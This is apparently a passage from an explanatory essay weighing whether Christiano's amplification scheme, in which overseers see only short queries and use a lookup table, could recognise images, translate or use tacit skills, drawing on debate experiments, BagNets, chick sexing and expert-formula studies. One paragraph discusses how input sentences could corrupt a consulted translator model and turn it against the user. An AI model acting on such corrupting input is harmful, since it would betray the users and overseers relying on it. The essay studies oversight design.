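| Table with 10^8 rows | 10 billion | 100 million |
| Large model, 1 trillion | 2 to 3.6 trillion | 20 to 36 billion |

By this measure, the table can store about as much as a language model with 3 to 5 billion parameters. Models of that size can hold a conversation, write simple programs and answer questions about a text. So the table isn't obviously too small to contain a useful amount of knowledge, although it can store far less than the largest models.

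But the comparison can't show that the table would be as capable as such a model, since a telephone directory could also contain 10 billion bits. A network applies all its parameters to thousands of words at once, whereas a table returns one row for one short query. What the network learns from one sentence can also change its response to many others, while changing one row of the table leaves the other rows as they were. Measuring memorised facts also doesn't show how many parameters a model uses for reasoning, so it can't be used to work out how small a core could be.

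The table could be made as capable as a small language model, but this wouldn't help Christiano. Pandey's smaller models store each parameter in about 4 bits, so the table has room for 2.5 billion parameters. A few thousand more rows could hold instructions for copies to do the multiplications and additions, with the text and all intermediate results behind pointers. The group would then give the same answers as the model, but its overseers would be the human transistors Dai objected to.

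### What reasoning alone can't provide

Language models let researchers try amplification with a reasoner trained on much of what people have written. But Dai later noted that AI companies seemed to be getting most of their gains from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. If models could reach any level of ability by consulting copies of themselves and learning from the result, one might expect companies to rely on that.

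Dai suggested three possible explanations. Today's language models might lack something that people have, in which case amplification would work with a better starting point. Human reasoning might have the same fault, in which case HCH would never have worked either. Or perhaps no reasoner can become arbitrarily capable just by repeating and combining its own thinking.

One reply was that language models have a fault that researchers can fix, but that HCH has a more basic limit. Reasoning can't make up for missing evidence. It can show what the known facts imply, and a group of copies may do this far better than one person. But if nobody has measured how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, measuring it works better than asking more copies. Even where the answer could be worked out in principle, an experiment often takes much less work. Weather forecasts have a stricter limit, because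 small measurement errors grow until they swamp the prediction, however well the forecaster reasons.

This counts against a closed group of overseers more than against Christiano's proposal as a whole, since he expects the core to gather information from the world. It also doesn't fully answer Dai's question, because missing evidence can't be the whole reason companies use reinforcement learning. They also use it in pure mathematics, where the definitions and axioms already contain everything needed for a proof.

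In mathematics, the checking program reliably checks each attempt, which the overseers have to do in amplification. Another commenter pointed out that a model also needs good instincts about which approaches to try, because there are enormously many. Models can learn such instincts from large collections of problems with checkable answers, though perhaps not far beyond the human range.

The two methods also have something in common. During reinforcement learning, a model may take a long time to find a solution and then learn to find similar ones quickly. Distillation is supposed to do much the same with the work of a large group. Teams of AI agents that divide up a long task make the methods even more similar. Christiano's copies could also use a proof checker, by passing it a pointer to the proof and reading a one-word verdict. They would have no such program for a question about taste,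 or about which problem is worth studying.

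## Recognising an image from questions about small parts

Christiano thinks overseers who each see only a few pixels could together recognise an image, even though people can't say how they recognise a cat at a glance. His evidence is a game he had played three times, and *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* quotes his description of it in full. Two debaters can see a picture and disagree about what it shows, and a judge who can't see it must decide who is right. One debater says it is a cat because it has pointed ears. When challenged, the debater says that two lines meeting at 60 degrees roughly separate the left ear from the background. The claims get simpler until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to look at.

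Christiano believes that the honest debater can win quite easily. He concludes that amplification could follow the same tree of claims in reverse, from the pixels up to the cat, and will therefore be able to classify images. Saunders notes that this process would look very different from a person using their eyes.

### From a cat to a pixel

Take a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels in sixteen shades, from 0 for black to 15 for white. A dispute about it might go like this, with positions counted in pixels from the left and from the top:

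| Step | Claim in dispute |
|---|---|
| Start | The picture shows a cat |
| 1 | There is a pointed ear at the upper left of the head |
| 2 | Two straight edges meet at the tip of the ear at about 60 degrees |
| 3 | One of these edges runs from (30, 40) to (40, 23) |
| 4 | Halfway along this edge, the background on the left is lighter than the fur on the right |
| 5 | The pixel at (33, 31) has shade 12 |

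The judge looks at the pixel, finds shade 12, and the honest debater wins.

Irving and colleagues built a website where people can play a version of the game with photographs of cats and dogs. The debaters talk to the judge and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background, and each debater may reveal one pixel per game. In their example, Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue that the photograph shows a dog, says that it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle she has drawn. Once Bob has no plausible answer left, Alice reveals a pixel that settles the dispute. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they only played it informally.

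The judge can learn a lot from one pixel because Bob, the opponent, can challenge what Alice says. If Alice names the colour of a pixel and Bob knows she is wrong, he can reveal the pixel and win. If he doesn't reveal it, the judge can treat her claim as true. Alice can describe hundreds of pixels this way without revealing any of them.

Some disputes can't be settled by checking a pixel, because the debaters can agree about every pixel and still disagree about what the pixels show. One person who played several rounds found disputes about the shape of a pupil fairly easy to settle, since an upright rectangle and a square differ at specific pixels. Disputes about whiskers were nearly impossible to settle, because a light pixel could belong to a whisker or to white fur.

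### Running the tree in reverse

If each claim in the example rests on four simpler ones, the full argument has 1,364 claims below the first, and 1,024 of them are about single pixels. To settle a dispute, a judge hears four claims at each of five steps and looks at one pixel. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe debate as a process in which the debaters understand the whole tree and the human verifies one path down it.

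In amplification, copies start without the tree, and no opponent confirms a claim by leaving it unchallenged. A copy that receives "Does [picture] contain a pointed ear?" doesn't know where the ear might be, how large it is or which way it tilts. Suppose copies have to try 100 versions of every claim above the level of pixels. Each claim then leads to 400 others at the next step, and copies look at pixels 400⁴ × 4 times, or about 10¹¹.

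| Job | Claims considered | Looks at pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Settle one dispute | 20 | 1 |
| Check a whole tree that somebody else has written | 1,364 | 1,024 |
| Find the tree, with 100 versions of each claim | about 10^11 | about 10^11 |

The last row is for cats alone. With 1,000 possible labels, it would be about 10^14.

The task is easier than this suggests, because the picture has only 10,000 pixels and nearly all of those looks are repeats. Copies that record their answers can work upwards from the pixels. They might first ask, at each of the 10,000 positions, whether there is an edge in each of eight directions, which takes 80,000 questions. They can then check for each of the about six million possible straight edges up to 20 pixels long by combining stored answers. For corners shaped like an ear, 10,000 positions, 36 directions and 10 sizes give 3.6 million possibilities. The total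 is around ten million questions, and the answers about edges and corners can be reused for every other label.

Queries would have to refer to positions through pointers, because specifying just two points in this picture directly would fill a 27-bit query. With pointers, neither the size of the table nor the amount of searching rules out Christiano's idea.

Knowing what to search for is harder. A rule that accepts any 60-degree corner above a head would also accept foxes and many dogs, and it would miss a cat with folded ears or its head turned away. In the game, the participants supply this knowledge. The player who had trouble with whiskers once argued for a cat by pointing out that its coat was tortoiseshell, a colouring that dogs can't have. A judge who didn't know this would have had to take the player's word for it. In amplification, such facts have to come from the table, from a source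 the copies can consult, or from examples.

### Questions about visible features

If something else can answer questions like "Does it have wings?", a table is quite well suited to choosing the questions and drawing a conclusion from the answers.

In *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* (2010), Steve Branson and colleagues used people's answers to questions about parts of a bird to identify its species. Most people can't identify a sparrow's species, but they can say what colour its tail is. The program played a visual version of twenty questions, choosing at each step the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the species. If eight species are equally likely, a reliable question that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, and one that splits them seven and one gives about half a bit.

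The test used 6,033 photographs of 200 bird species and 25 questions covering 288 visual attributes. Paid online workers answered the questions and said how confident they were. Hays gives the results in a university lecture, *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing*. Computer vision alone identified 19% of the birds, the workers' answers alone 66%, and the two together 69%. In another test, people stopped as soon as the program had found the right bird, and adding computer vision reduced the average number of questions from 11.11 to 6.43. Hays points out that this result assumes people always recognise the right bird when the program offers it.

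Branson, Van Horn and colleagues (2014), in *The Ignorant Led by the Blind*, extended the system to 312 yes-or-no questions, 29 questions with several options, and 15 requests to click on a part of the bird, such as the beak. These changes and better computer vision cut the average time to identify a bird from 58.4 to 20.5 seconds. The researchers describe the method as turning one hard classification into a sequence of easy ones.

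For each species, this system mostly stores how people tend to answer each question about it. With 200 species and 312 yes-or-no questions, that is 62,400 numbers. Copies could compile such a record by counting answers about labelled photographs, and it would fit easily into the table or into storage. So for birds, a definition in terms of visible features is small and easy to learn. But experts had picked out most of the features beforehand, and although the questions were short, the people answering them looked at the whole photograph.

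Newer systems replace the people with a neural network. Their general method, information pursuit, also picks questions by how much they should reduce uncertainty, and stops when one label is likely enough. *Interpretable by Design* (2022) applied it to images of birds and to black-and-white images of digits and clothes, using a statistical model of how answers and labels go together. *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2023) also used training to select the questions. It started from about 300,000 short phrases that language models had written, and learned a list of fewer than 1,000 for each set of images. The yes-or-no answers come from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures.

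The system identified a jellyfish from CLIP's yes-or-no answers. CLIP answered yes to "spaghetti-like strands", no to "lizard", yes to "swims" and no to a quacking duck. It then wrongly answered yes to "anemone", which left jellyfish and sea anemone as the main candidates. When asked next whether the picture resembled a UFO, CLIP answered yes because of the bell-shaped body. After two more questions, about fur and insects, the system settled on a jellyfish.

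| Pictures | Labels | Questions | Correct | Possible sets of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, everyday objects | 10 | 10 | 95.1% | 1,024 |
| CIFAR-100, everyday objects | 100 | 50 | 75.2% | about 10^15 |
| ImageNet-100, photographs | 100 | 50 | 84.0% | about 10^15 |
| CUB-200, birds | 200 | 100 | 74.5% | about 10^30 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 100 | 82.4% | about 10^30 |

The last column matters for Christiano's proposal because each question depends only on the earlier questions and answers. A table could therefore replace the networks that choose questions and name the object. For ten questions, it would need 1,023 rows to choose the questions and 1,024 to give the final labels. A table of about 2,000 rows could classify 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. A hundred questions would need about 10^30 rows to cover every set of answers, so copies would instead have to combine the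 answers in smaller groups, for example by adding up evidence.

One-word answers lose some information. When Kolek and colleagues let CLIP give graded answers, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 81.7% on birds and from 75.2% to 82.5% on CIFAR-100. They think that matching ordinary classifiers will require a model that answers more reliably than CLIP. The method also relies on CLIP to interpret the image. CLIP processes the entire image for every question, and "spaghetti-like strands" describes something much more complex than a pixel.

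### Looking at patches

A further restriction is to show the answerer only part of the picture. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) trained networks called BagNets that see only one small patch of a 224-by-224-pixel picture at a time. The network scores each patch for every ImageNet label, such as "flamingo" or "typewriter keyboard". The system then averages each label's scores over all patches, ignoring their positions, and picks the label with the highest average.

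With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the right label was among the top five guesses 80.5% of the time, about as often as for AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, this rose to 87.6%. Brendel and Bethge also tried reducing the answer for each patch to one bit per label, recording only whether there was evidence for that label. With a suitable threshold, the version with larger patches lost only three or four percentage points.

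This is encouraging for decomposition. Each patch covers at most about 2% of the picture, the answers can be very short, and the rule for combining them is addition, which needs a few hundred rows. No step has to identify an ear or work out how it relates to the head. VGG-16, a popular network that processes the whole picture, works somewhat like this too. It classified 90.1% of ordinary pictures correctly, and 79.4% after a program scrambled their overall shapes but kept local textures. The scrambling made the pictures much harder for people to recognise.

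But the trees that BagNets follow look nothing like Christiano's. BagNets recognise a tench, a kind of fish, mainly by human fingers against a greenish background, because people who catch one tend to hold it up for a photograph. They recognise a bridegroom by the place where the suit meets the neck, and a book jacket by its lettering, so they also mistake T-shirts with writing on them for book jackets. Because they add up evidence this way, five separate wheels count more strongly as a bicycle than a bicycle does. A debater who honestly gave the network's reason for answering "tench", that the image contains fingers, would probably lose.

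Brendel and Bethge conclude that ImageNet can be solved without using how parts fit together, and that networks trained on it should fail on cartoons, which lack the textures of its images. Sketches are a useful check because they consist almost entirely of lines. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* reports that networks trained on sketches learn to build larger features from the spatial relations between smaller ones. But these larger features were mostly local, covering at most 4 or 5% of the picture, or about 47 by 47 pixels.

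In BagNets, the answer for each patch comes from a deep network, not from a rule that anyone could write down. Older systems were closer to a table. Before deep learning, programmers designed the local features by hand, and the system counted how often each kind occurred and passed the counts to a trained classifier. The best of these systems had the right label among its top five guesses 75% of the time. This is better evidence for Christiano than anything in the newer work, because written rules processed the pixels. Those rules described general patterns of light and dark, not specific things such as ears. The knowledge of what a cat looks like was in the classifier, which had learned it from labelled pictures.

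### How little a person can recognise

People can recognise an object from very little of a picture, but there is a sharp lower limit. *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision* (Ullman, Assif and colleagues, 2016) looked for the smallest fragments of photographs that people can still recognise. The researchers cropped each picture or lowered its resolution in small steps until more than half of the participants failed to name the object. A fragment counted as minimal if people could recognise it but could not recognise any of the five slightly reduced versions made from it. Minimal fragments are typically around fifteen pixels across. Over 15,000 people took part, so that nobody's answer depended on having seen a larger version first.

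Ullman's *Minimal Images Class* shows one pair of images in which 93% of people recognised the fragment and 3% recognised a slightly smaller version. In another pair, the figure dropped from 79% to zero. On average, recognition fell by 71 percentage points between the fragment and its smaller version. It fell by only 14 points for the computer models of the time on the same fragments. The researchers concluded that people use features and processes that the models lacked. The comparison was partly unfair, because they had selected fragments at the edge of human ability. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes a follow-up in which a machine searched for fragments that were fragile in the same way, so that researchers could test both people and machines on them.

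The drop in human performance is evidence against the idea that low-bandwidth overseers could use their own eyesight. A piece of fifteen by fifteen pixels in sixteen shades contains 900 bits, nine times as much as the largest query Christiano considered, and people mostly cannot recognise what a slightly smaller piece shows. If overseers see 6 to 24 pixels, as Saunders calculated, they can report that the left side is lighter than the right, but the system has to recognise the object by combining their reports. Each kind of object had an average of 16.9 minimal fragments, though, so a system that misses the ear may still find an eye or a paw.

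### Judging a digit from four pixels

One experiment restricted the answerer, called the judge, to a few pixels. Irving and colleagues had two programs play the debate game with images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels on a side. Both debaters see the digit, but one has to argue for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing pixels until the judge has seen four or six, and the judge then decides which of the two answers fits those pixels better. OpenAI explains that the image represents more information than a human could take in, and each revealed pixel represents a point in a discussion.

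The judge was a neural network that had already learned to name digits from randomly chosen pixels. The debaters were search programs that had full access to the judge and tried 10,000 continuations before each move. They could reveal only pixels that weren't black.

| | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, where the liar may change its story | 59.7% | 74.4% |
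| Debate, where the liar must name a digit at the start | 85.2% | 88.9% |

Four well-chosen pixels are enough to settle most disputes. Most successful lies involved 8s and 9s, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, probably because the honest debater couldn't show a black pixel where an 8 would have a line.

The difference between the first row and the last shows how much it helps to have the pixels chosen by someone who already knows the digit. A group of copies trying to identify the digit has no such helper, but it can ask about many random sets of pixels and combine the results. Other researchers later ran a version of the experiment in which the judge saw four of 36 square cells. They compared debate with averaging the judge's opinion over all 58,905 ways of choosing four cells. When the judge had trained only on random cells, debate was at most 2.9 percentage points more accurate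 than averaging on any of six sets of images. Averaging over every choice of cells can thus make up for not knowing which cells to choose, at least when the pictures are small. Both methods were still far less accurate than a classifier that saw the whole picture.

In the original experiment, the queries were small enough for Christiano's purposes. The table below shows how much each answerer saw at one time. For a fair comparison, it counts all pixels in sixteen shades of grey, and for the digits it includes the information about pixel positions.

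| Study | What the answerer saw | Bits | Who or what answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* | Whole photograph | over 100,000 | Person |
| Kolek and colleagues | Whole photograph | about 200,000 | Trained network |
| Brendel and Bethge, larger patches | 33 × 33 pixels | 4,356 | Trained network |
| Brendel and Bethge, smaller patches | 17 × 17 pixels | 1,156 | Trained network |
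| Ullman and colleagues | About 15 × 15 pixels | 900 | Person |
| Irving and colleagues | 6 pixels | 72 | Trained network |
| Irving and colleagues | 4 pixels | 50 | Trained network |

Only the digit judge works with fewer than 100 bits. A lookup table with about 10^15 rows could replace the four-pixel version and decide disputes equally well. But the judge learned which pixels suggest a 4 and which a 9 from millions of training examples, not from hand-written rules, and a core of general reasoning moves would have to learn this by itself.

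### Learning what an ear looks like

Copies could start by searching 500 labelled photographs of cats and 500 of dogs for sharp corners above the head, and counting how many of each have them. If 400 of the cats and 100 of the dogs do, an animal with such a corner is a cat four times out of five. The copies can repeat the count for corners of 50 or 70 degrees and keep the angle that separates the animals best. At ten million questions per photograph, the search would take about 10^10 queries. None of the rows would contain anything about cats or ears, so this is a small case of general moves extracting a concept from data.

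The task gets harder when single features aren't enough. An ear, for example, is a corner of a certain size, on top of something round, with fur of a certain texture inside it. If copies have 1,000 simple features, there are about 500,000 pairs and 41 billion groups of four. The copies can't count them all, so they have to guess which combinations are promising. In the bird experiments, people who had written a field guide provided this guidance. For Kolek's questions and for BagNets, it came from gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, which adjusts all features a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the errors.

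Copies could carry out gradient descent with the multiplication rows, though they would again be human transistors. The six-pixel digit judge trained on 30,000 batches of 128 images, or 3.84 million images including repeats. Such a network needs tens of millions of multiplications per image during training, or around 10^14 in total. If each multiplication took 140 queries, as 351 × 5,019 did, training would take more than 10^16 queries. The resulting judge names 59.4% of digits correctly from random pixels.

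It would take far less work to let copies consult an ordinary trained network, just as Christiano would let them consult a translator. They could ask CLIP Kolek's questions and use the 2,000-row table to name the object. The recognising would no longer come from the table, and the copies would have to decide how far to trust each answer. The UFO question shows one way to do this, since it corrected the false report of an anemone without anybody looking at the picture.

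## Skills that people have but cannot explain

People do many things well without knowing how, such as recognising a cat or translating a sentence. Wei Dai used translation to argue that an overseer who answers only short queries must lose abilities that the same person has when working normally.

### A translator who never sees a sentence

Take an overseer who is a good translator from French into English. Years of reading and listening have shaped the connections between the translator's brain cells, and the skill is in those connections. Nobody can inspect them and write down the rules. The translator can only read a sentence and see what English comes to mind. The argument then goes as follows:

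- The translator can use the skill only on whole sentences, with some of their context.
- An overseer who answers short queries never sees a whole sentence.
- So copies of the translator who answer short queries can't use the skill, however many copies there are.

Christiano had described the same problem more abstractly in *Capability amplification* (2019), an essay first published in 2016. He imagines that his brain contains a random function, which turns any string of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. The only way to learn the answer for a string is to read it to him at one digit per second. If copies of him work for N seconds each, they can give the answer for any string of up to N digits. Even a billion copies can only guess the answer for a string of N + 1 digits, because the answers for shorter strings give no information about it.

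Real translation isn't random, so the short pieces reveal something. In "Son avocat n'est pas encore mûr", the word "avocat" could mean a lawyer or an avocado. A copy that sees only that word can't choose, but it can ask what the rest of the sentence says about [avocat], and another copy that sees "pas encore mûr" can reply "not ripe yet". Irony is harder because there may be no single phrase that reveals it.

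Engineers have in effect tested how well translation works when it is done in short pieces. For about a decade, the leading translation programs looked up phrases in enormous tables, compiled by counting which phrases matched in texts that exist in both languages. *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) found that allowing phrases of more than three words made little difference. In 2016 Google replaced its phrase-based system with a neural network that processed whole sentences, and human raters found about 60% fewer errors in simple sentences. The network differed from the old system in other ways too, so the improvement can't all be credited to the use of whole sentences. Pieces of three words were enough for a service that millions of people used, but the translations lost a good deal of what a better translator would keep.

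### Learning French again

Christiano accepts that the system's French would get worse with each round of amplification until it had none left. He thinks this may not matter, because knowing something about the world is different from being able to learn it. For him, the important test is whether people who had never learned French would still be universal. If so, enough copies of them could learn French again from the same books and French speakers that the translator learned from.

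*Capability amplification* explains when a loss of this kind would be serious. If the function in Christiano's head is random, any other random function would do as well. If it contains details of his values, a system without it could still avoid obvious disasters and leave people in control while it learned more. The loss would be most serious if the function contains knowledge of how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a rival system that kept this knowledge might win.

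Dai's objection to consulting experts applies here too, since a large piece of text may corrupt an outside translator and a small one doesn't let the translator use the skill. This dilemma seems manageable for translation. Copies can send an outside translator a pointer to the whole sentence, so that the translator reads all of it and no overseer does. If the sentence contains an argument that turns the translator against the user, the translation may be wrong or malicious, but the translator doesn't decide what the system does next, and the copies read the result only a few words at a time. The copies can also mix in sentences whose translations they already know, which would expose a translator who is careless or always dishonest. Comparing several translators helps less, since a sentence that corrupts one might corrupt them all. Christiano claims only that using outside experts keeps this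 risk separate from the training of the overseers. That separation helps less when the system has to absorb an expert's judgement and rely on it everywhere, as it would with knowledge of what users mean.

Dai raised a deeper objection about human values that applies equally to French. People learn by changing the connections in their brains in response to experience, and they can't explain how. The translator can't explain how to learn French any better than how to use it. Having the copies learn French again would therefore require an explicit method of learning.

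Counting matching phrases and gradient descent are both methods of learning from examples, and a few thousand rows could describe either. But they need far more text than a person does. A child of thirteen has typically heard or read fewer than about 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions. Copies could probably regain French this way, because so much French text is available. They would have more trouble with a skill that people pick up from a few hundred examples.

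### Sorting chicks

The philosopher Michael Polanyi named this kind of knowledge "tacit knowledge". He summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to describe it. Police kits let a witness assemble a likeness from pictures of noses and mouths, but Polanyi pointed out that the witness still can't say how they match a picture to the nose they remember.

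Polanyi also thought that having the rule may not help. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers to that side, and for a given lean, the radius of the curve has to grow with the square of the speed. At a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 10.5 metres at 3 metres per second and 42 metres at 6 metres per second. Cyclists don't know this rule and couldn't calculate with it while riding. This is less of a problem for Christiano's proposal, because the copies can take as long as they like over a calculation, but somebody still has to find the rule.

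Telling male chicks from female ones on the day they hatch is a popular example of a skill without a known rule. Egg producers want to do this early so they don't waste money feeding males. In *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), experts say they often have no idea how they decide. One said of a bird, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, looked for a rule that distinguishes male chicks from females. Biederman had tried on and off for almost twenty years to find the difference in a published set of pictures. He and Shiffrar then interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sorted 55 million chicks in fifty years, and asked him to circle the important part of each picture. Carlson circled a bump about the size of a pinhead. The two psychologists noticed that it bulged outwards in males and was flat or pointed in females,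 and Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of this difference.

The rule fit on a single sheet, which novices read in about a minute. The novices sorted eighteen pictures before and after reading it, and five professionals sorted the same pictures. Because the set contained many rare types, the right-hand column gives scores adjusted for how common each type is.

| | Correct on the 18 pictures | Adjusted for common types |
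|---|---|---|
| Novices before reading the sheet | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after reading it | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Novices who took the test twice without the sheet got slightly worse. Novices who read the sheet began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between their scores and the professionals' scores on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

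A minute of reading didn't make anyone a professional. Professionals needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, and several years to learn the rare types. One professional counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard of more than a thousand. Experts working with live birds can press the bump to see it change shape, and they are about 99.4% accurate at some 960 birds an hour. In the 1960s one hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake. At those rates, an expert would earn 78 cents per hundred birds, and someone who was 89.8% accurate would lose $2.67.

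Even a thousand types for each sex would be a small addition to a table with 10^8 rows. Low-bandwidth overseers would have more trouble seeing that a bump was "round and fullish like a ball or watermelon", which the sheet's readers could already do. Copies could check this by taking three points along its edge and calculating whether the middle one lies outside the straight line between the other two, but they would first have to find the bump among the surrounding folds of skin. The experiment shows that the expert's special knowledge was small compared with the ordinary eyesight it depended on, but it doesn't explain that eyesight.

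Horsey thinks that most skills of this kind rely on separate clues that people use without noticing. In 1940 Britain needed more people who could identify aircraft, but skilled enthusiasts couldn't explain how they did it, so instructors had to develop the training partly by trial and error. Modern courses point out particular features, and soldiers improve. Experienced birdwatchers recognise distant birds by an overall impression that they call "jizz". Horsey describes a crowd that gathered to see a wading bird whose jizz nobody recognised. When it came closer, it turned out to be a common species without its tail, and this one missing clue had changed the whole impression. Experiments suggest that reading also relies on unnoticed clues. People asked whether "rows" is a flower often say yes, so they must be using the sounds of the letters, even though they feel that they take in the word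 at a glance.

This evidence weakens the step from "the expert can't explain it" to "there is no rule", but rules can still be hard to find. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the work on DENDRAL, called extracting knowledge from experts the bottleneck in building such programs. An expert would state a rule, look at a case where it failed, and add an exception. Then the next case would need another exception. In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. One came from interviews with a plant pathologist, and a program derived the other from about 300 diagnosed plants. On new plants, the pathologist's rules ranked the right disease first 72% of the time and the program's rules 97.5%. People could easily read the program's rules, which the pathologist hadn't been able to produce, and by one account the pathologist then adopted them.

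### Formulas that imitate experts

Researchers can also skip the interview and fit a formula to an expert's decisions. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, did this with 29 clinical psychologists. Each had judged 861 psychiatric patients from a personality questionnaire that gave eleven scores per patient, and had rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic and not neurotic. Goldberg found the eleven weights that best reproduced each psychologist's ratings:

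rating = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₁₁ × score₁₁.

He built the formulas without using the patients' actual diagnoses, but 25 of the 29 matched those diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated did. When he built each formula from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, it was still more accurate than the psychologist 72% of the time.

| | Correlation with the actual diagnosis |
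|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Formula fitted to a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Formula fitted to the average of all 29 | 0.33 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Best psychologist | 0.39 |
| Simple formula from earlier research on real diagnoses | 0.44 |

The formulas win because people are inconsistent. Psychologists get tired or distracted and may judge the same scores differently on another day, and a formula never does. An equation that Goldberg used separates this effect from the rest:

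psychologist's accuracy = formula's accuracy × consistency + remainder.

Consistency here means how closely the formula reproduces the psychologist's ratings. The typical psychologist's accuracy (0.28) is roughly the formula's accuracy (0.31) times the psychologist's consistency (0.77), plus 0.04. Inconsistency lowers the psychologist's accuracy by about 0.07. The added 0.04 comes from something the formula misses, perhaps a telling combination of scores. The formula loses that 0.04 but gains more by being consistent. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, most of the inconsistency cancelled out, and the average was slightly more accurate than the formula fitted to it.

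A lookup table is also perfectly consistent, so it would get this benefit automatically. Copies with the digit rows can easily do eleven multiplications and ten additions. The simple formula in the last row only adds three of the scores and subtracts two others, so it needs no multiplication.

Later research mostly agrees, though the advantage is small for experts. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 52 tasks from medicine, business, education and other fields. The formula did better than the person it imitated in 42 of them. It raised the correlation by 0.07 on average, with a gain of 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, though the uncertainty range for experts includes zero. For weather forecasters it made no difference. Psychologists who estimated people's intelligence from ink-blot tests beat their formulas by 0.14 to 0.17, and a group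 of students beat theirs by 0.19. An earlier and larger review, *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth), covered 259 task settings from 78 papers and also found that the advantage varied widely.

In *Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 1,440 Americans guessed the average high temperature for each month in cities around the world, without receiving feedback. Models trained only on their guesses predicted the temperatures better than the guesses did, and the improvement was largest for cities in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed.

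The success of formulas whose weights are copied from an expert is weak evidence that they capture what the expert knows, because random weights can also do well. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) compared experts' hiring decisions about 847 people with formulas that used randomly chosen weights. As long as a formula used the same weights for everyone, it reliably beat the experts. Presumably a higher test score or rating was always a sign of a better candidate, so any sensible way of adding them up worked.

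These studies also start after much of the skilled work is done. Goldberg's psychologists received eleven numbers about each patient and never met the patients. In one of the medical tasks, pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from slides of tissue. A formula could combine their ratings of nine features of each slide about as well as they could, but the pathologists first had to look through the microscope and rate those features. Such results are good evidence that a table can combine an expert's observations, but the table would still need those observations as input.

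### When explaining makes things worse

Putting a skill into words can also damage it. In 1990 the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber's face, while others did an unrelated task. Those who had described the face were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick the robber out of a line-up. Schooler called this verbal overshadowing.

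More than twenty laboratories repeated the experiment in 2014. The difference was only 4 percentage points when people wrote the description straight after the video, but 16 points when they wrote it twenty minutes later, shortly before the line-up. The effect is therefore real but depends on timing. The robber was in every line-up, so part of the drop may have come from people becoming more cautious about choosing anybody, rather than from a worse memory of the face.

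Language models can also do worse when they reason in steps. Ryan Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested models on six kinds of task that people do worse when they think deliberately. Writing out reasoning steps harmed the models' performance on three of them: recognising faces, learning labels that have exceptions, and judging whether strings of letters follow a hidden grammar. On the grammar task, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 36.3 percentage points below GPT-4o answering directly. When GPT-4o reasoned in steps, it needed more than four times as many passes through the examples to learn the labels, apparently because it kept looking for a general rule instead of memorising the exceptions, as chick sexers do with the rare types.

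The other three tasks showed no such pattern, partly because models don't share the human limits that cause the trouble, such as a small working memory. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague and colleagues, 2024) found that written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and formal logic. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested sixteen models on finding patterns in examples and found that direct answers were generally better. The models in all these studies are now old, and newer ones may choose better steps.

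The hidden rule in the grammar task is tiny. The psychologist Arthur Reber introduced such grammars in the 1960s, and each is a machine with a few states whose full table has perhaps a dozen rows. People who memorise some of its strings can later judge new ones more accurately than chance, but they can't state the rule. Later experiments suggested that they mostly notice whether pairs of neighbouring letters look familiar. With five letters there are only 25 pairs, so copies could easily count them. So there is an explicit method that needs only very short queries, but neither people nor o1-preview find it when they try to reason the task out. The harm comes from choosing a bad explicit method. A core of reasoning has this problem too, because it has to choose its own methods.

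Newer models also solve more and more problems without writing out their reasoning. If models need fewer written steps as they improve, filling Christiano's table by recording the steps that a strong model writes would miss a growing part of how models reach their answers.

### Stated, fitted or neither

For a lookup table, whether anybody can recover a skill in another form matters more than whether experts can explain it. With chicks and soybeans, people eventually found a rule they could state. Such a rule can go directly into the table's rows or be stored as a short text. It may take years to find, but then anyone can check it.

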